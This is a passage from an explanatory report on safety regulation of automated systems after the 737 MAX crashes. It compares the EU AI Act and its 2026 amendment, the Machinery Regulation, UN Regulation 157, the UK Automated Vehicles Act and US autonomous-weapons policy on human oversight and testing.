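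Congress had also relaxed the Act's requirement that newly certified airliners have a modern crew-alerting system. In December 2022 it limited the requirement to designs whose manufacturers had applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020, which excluded the MAX 7 and MAX 10. Congress instead required two improvements to all 737 MAX aircraft, according to FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). One is a synthetic angle-of-attack system, which estimates the angle from other measurements as a check on the two sensors. The other is a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings.

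The MAX 10 already has these improvements, and its certification set the deadlines for the rest of the fleet:

- From October 2027, the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate to a newly built 737 MAX without them.
- From October 2029, airlines may not operate any 737 MAX without them.

The improvements address a problem that the MCAS redesign left unsolved. A false sensor reading can no longer cause repeated nose-down commands, but it can still set off the stick shaker, which continued throughout Lion Air flight 043. Silencing it would remove a major distraction. But pilots could silence a genuine warning by mistake, so they need the synthetic reading to help them tell which warnings are false.

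Because Congress tied the deadlines to the MAX 10, every month the FAA spent examining the new model also delayed the improvements to aircraft already carrying passengers. Some of those aircraft may fly without them until almost eleven years after the Lion Air crash. Congress could have set a fixed date for the existing fleet, but Boeing would then have had to get the new equipment approved separately.

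### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts most of its safety requirements on high-risk AI systems. These include AI safety components in products that need independent assessment, such as lifts and medical devices, and systems for listed sensitive uses, such as safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply. Aircraft and cars have their own EU safety laws, so legislators have to write the AI requirements into those laws, and EASA has proposed a version for aviation.

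Article 13 requires the provider, which develops the system, to make it transparent enough that the deployer, which uses it, can interpret and appropriately use its output. The instructions must give the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the known circumstances that may create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Boeing's manual for the original MCAS would not have met these requirements if the Act had applied to it. Unlike medical device testing in the United States, the Act does not require the provider to check whether users understand the instructions.

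Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, override it, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

However, neither article requires the provider to show that a person has time to act before the harm occurs. The reference to a safe state is more helpful, because a switch that stops the machine may leave it in danger. On Ethiopian 302, the cutout switches stopped MCAS but left the aircraft badly out of trim.

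Article 15 requires systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. Providers may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve robustness, but the article does not require them. Under Article 9, providers must test a high-risk system before selling it, using measures and thresholds they have set in advance, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

The Act permits testing in real-world conditions but does not require it. Article 60 mainly protects the people involved in such tests. A provider needs an approved plan, informed consent in most cases, and qualified supervisors. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once by the same length. The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which is possible for a credit application but not after a machine has already moved.

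As adopted in 2024, Article 60 covered only the listed uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to AI in regulated products. Permission for a trial does little to ensure that companies test with typical users and real faults, so the quality of testing depends on technical standards.

### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, lists among its reasons for changing the timetable that those standards were late and that the national bodies that assess compliance were slow to be set up. It postponed the high-risk requirements for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

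The amendment also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and into the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. Machine makers had complained about having to meet two overlapping laws. The Machinery Regulation already covers learned components, and its rules are more specific than the AI Act's for a robot arm. A machine that changes its own behaviour may not go beyond its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The manufacturer must also remove hazards through design where possible before relying on protective devices or warnings, an order Boeing did not follow with MCAS.

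The European Union has narrowed its definition of a safety function, which could weaken protection. The function's purpose, as the provider defines it, must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Functions that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance do not count. If a lift company trained software to shorten queues by closing the doors sooner, its purpose would be efficiency, but a mistake could close the doors on a passenger. Regulators need the other half of the AI Act's original definition of a safety component for such cases, because it included parts whose failure endangers people. Boeing's MCAS was similar in that it was built to correct the feel of the control column, but its failure was dangerous.

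The other change is to training requirements. The 2024 Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, but companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The European Union argues that the strict duty did not suit every company and especially burdened small ones. That argument is reasonable for an office that uses a chatbot, but the weaker duty makes the separate requirement to appoint competent overseers more important for high-risk systems.

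### Automated cars

UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply when they approve new cars, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver watching the road. It took effect in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which rose to 130 km/h in 2023. The car must monitor whether the driver is available, and record when the system switches on or off and when it asks the driver to take over.

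If the driver does not respond to that request, the car must stop itself, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Ten seconds is not long enough to guarantee a response, since the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study took more than 25, but it is acceptable because the car must be able to stop without the driver's help.

The regulation also forbids the automation to cause any crash that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Under the guidance, when another vehicle cuts in ahead, the car must avoid any crash that a model driver would avoid. This driver needs 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Testers can check this standard on a track, unlike a general requirement to drive safely. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a regulation for all kinds of automated driving. It relies more on a safety case from the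 manufacturer and on reports from cars in service.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver, but harder to measure because nobody collects crash statistics for careful drivers alone.

The Act is clearer about responsibility. While an approved car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and the company behind the system is responsible instead. This reduces the risk, described by Elish, that the nearest person is blamed for a machine they could not control. Giving regulators false safety information, or withholding safety information from them, can lead to two years in prison, or up to 14 if someone dies or is seriously injured. Those penalties are far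 heavier than the $500,000 fine that Cruise agreed to pay.

### Autonomous weapons

The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons covers systems that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each attack. That judgment can include deciding beforehand where, when and against what a weapon may operate.

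It requires the most realistic testing of any entry in the table. The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. If it cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request the operator's input. Developers must test it again after changes, including those that result from machine learning. The interface must be understandable to trained operators and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

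Senior officials review most such weapons before development begins and again before the forces use them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, are exempt because a person could not approve each shot in time. As a result, the reviews do not cover some of the weapons whose supervisors have the least time to intervene.

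### Compliance and safety

The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that an aircraft can comply with every applicable rule and still be unsafe. Boeing and the FAA had followed the required process for modified aircraft during the 737 MAX's certification. The newer laws have a similar weakness, because a manufacturer could comply by disclosing a system in thousands of pages that nobody reads closely, or by giving an overseer a stop button that works only in a quiet test room.

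Much depends on who checks.

| Law | Who checks | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation Act | The FAA, with some findings delegated to the manufacturer | In force since 2020, but some duties await regulations |
| EU AI Act | The provider itself for most listed uses; often an independent body for products | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for products |
| EU Machinery Regulation | An independent body for learned safety functions; the manufacturer for many other machines | January 2027 |
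| UN Regulation No. 157 | National approval authorities | Since 2021 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Government regulators | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior defence officials | Current version since January 2023 |

Regulators reply that their checks are now more thorough. The FAA cites its direct review of the MAX 7 and its inspectors in Boeing's factories. In May 2025, it also renewed for three years Boeing's authority to act on its behalf, and it has let the company resume issuing airworthiness certificates for new aircraft. Issuing these certificates means checking that each aircraft matches the approved design, so the FAA is delegating less than if it let Boeing judge a new flight-control function.

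Manufacturers are even more confident. After the MAX 7 approval, their American trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association, called the safety system "the benchmark for the world". Boeing (2026) cited nearly 1,000 test flights and extensive safety assessments for the MAX 10. This shows how much work the company did, but not how many of the flights or simulator sessions tested the assumptions about ordinary crews, which is where the first safety case failed.

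Several laws are worded vaguely, which makes compliance harder to check. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but has to interpret what counts as "effective" oversight, a "realistic" response time or "appropriate" judgement. Green's objection to oversight policies applies here, because an untested promise of human control may make a bad system easier to approve.

Legislators have good reason to state the aim in law and leave exact figures to standards that experts can revise, because a precise figure can be wrong. The three-second response time that Boeing used was easy to apply, but it was wrong for a failure that pilots first had to diagnose. If the law leaves out the figures, it should also require evidence for each intervention that a manufacturer counts on. For Article 14, that could mean a trial in which typical users face an unannounced fault and the provider reports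 how many stopped the system in time. An inspector could check such a report without deciding what "effective" means in general.

### Delay and cost

Stricter rules take time and money, and they can delay safety improvements, as they did for the 737 MAX fleet. Small manufacturers may struggle to pay for assessments that a large company can easily afford.

Some regulatory changes save money with little risk. In June 2026 the FAA proposed changes to its airliner standards that the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) describes as "deregulatory and relieving". AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* reports that they cover areas such as emergency exits, lavatory fire protection and the controls for propellers and thrust reversers, and often align American rules with European ones. A manufacturer that no longer has to satisfy two versions of the same rule can spend the savings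 on better tests.

The European postponement is harder to judge. The European Union maintains that its changes do not reduce the level of protection, and companies could not sensibly have complied with standards that did not exist. But the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly. A company that sells an AI component for lifts in early 2028 may therefore never have to make that version meet the requirements, even though the lifts could remain in use for 20 years or more.
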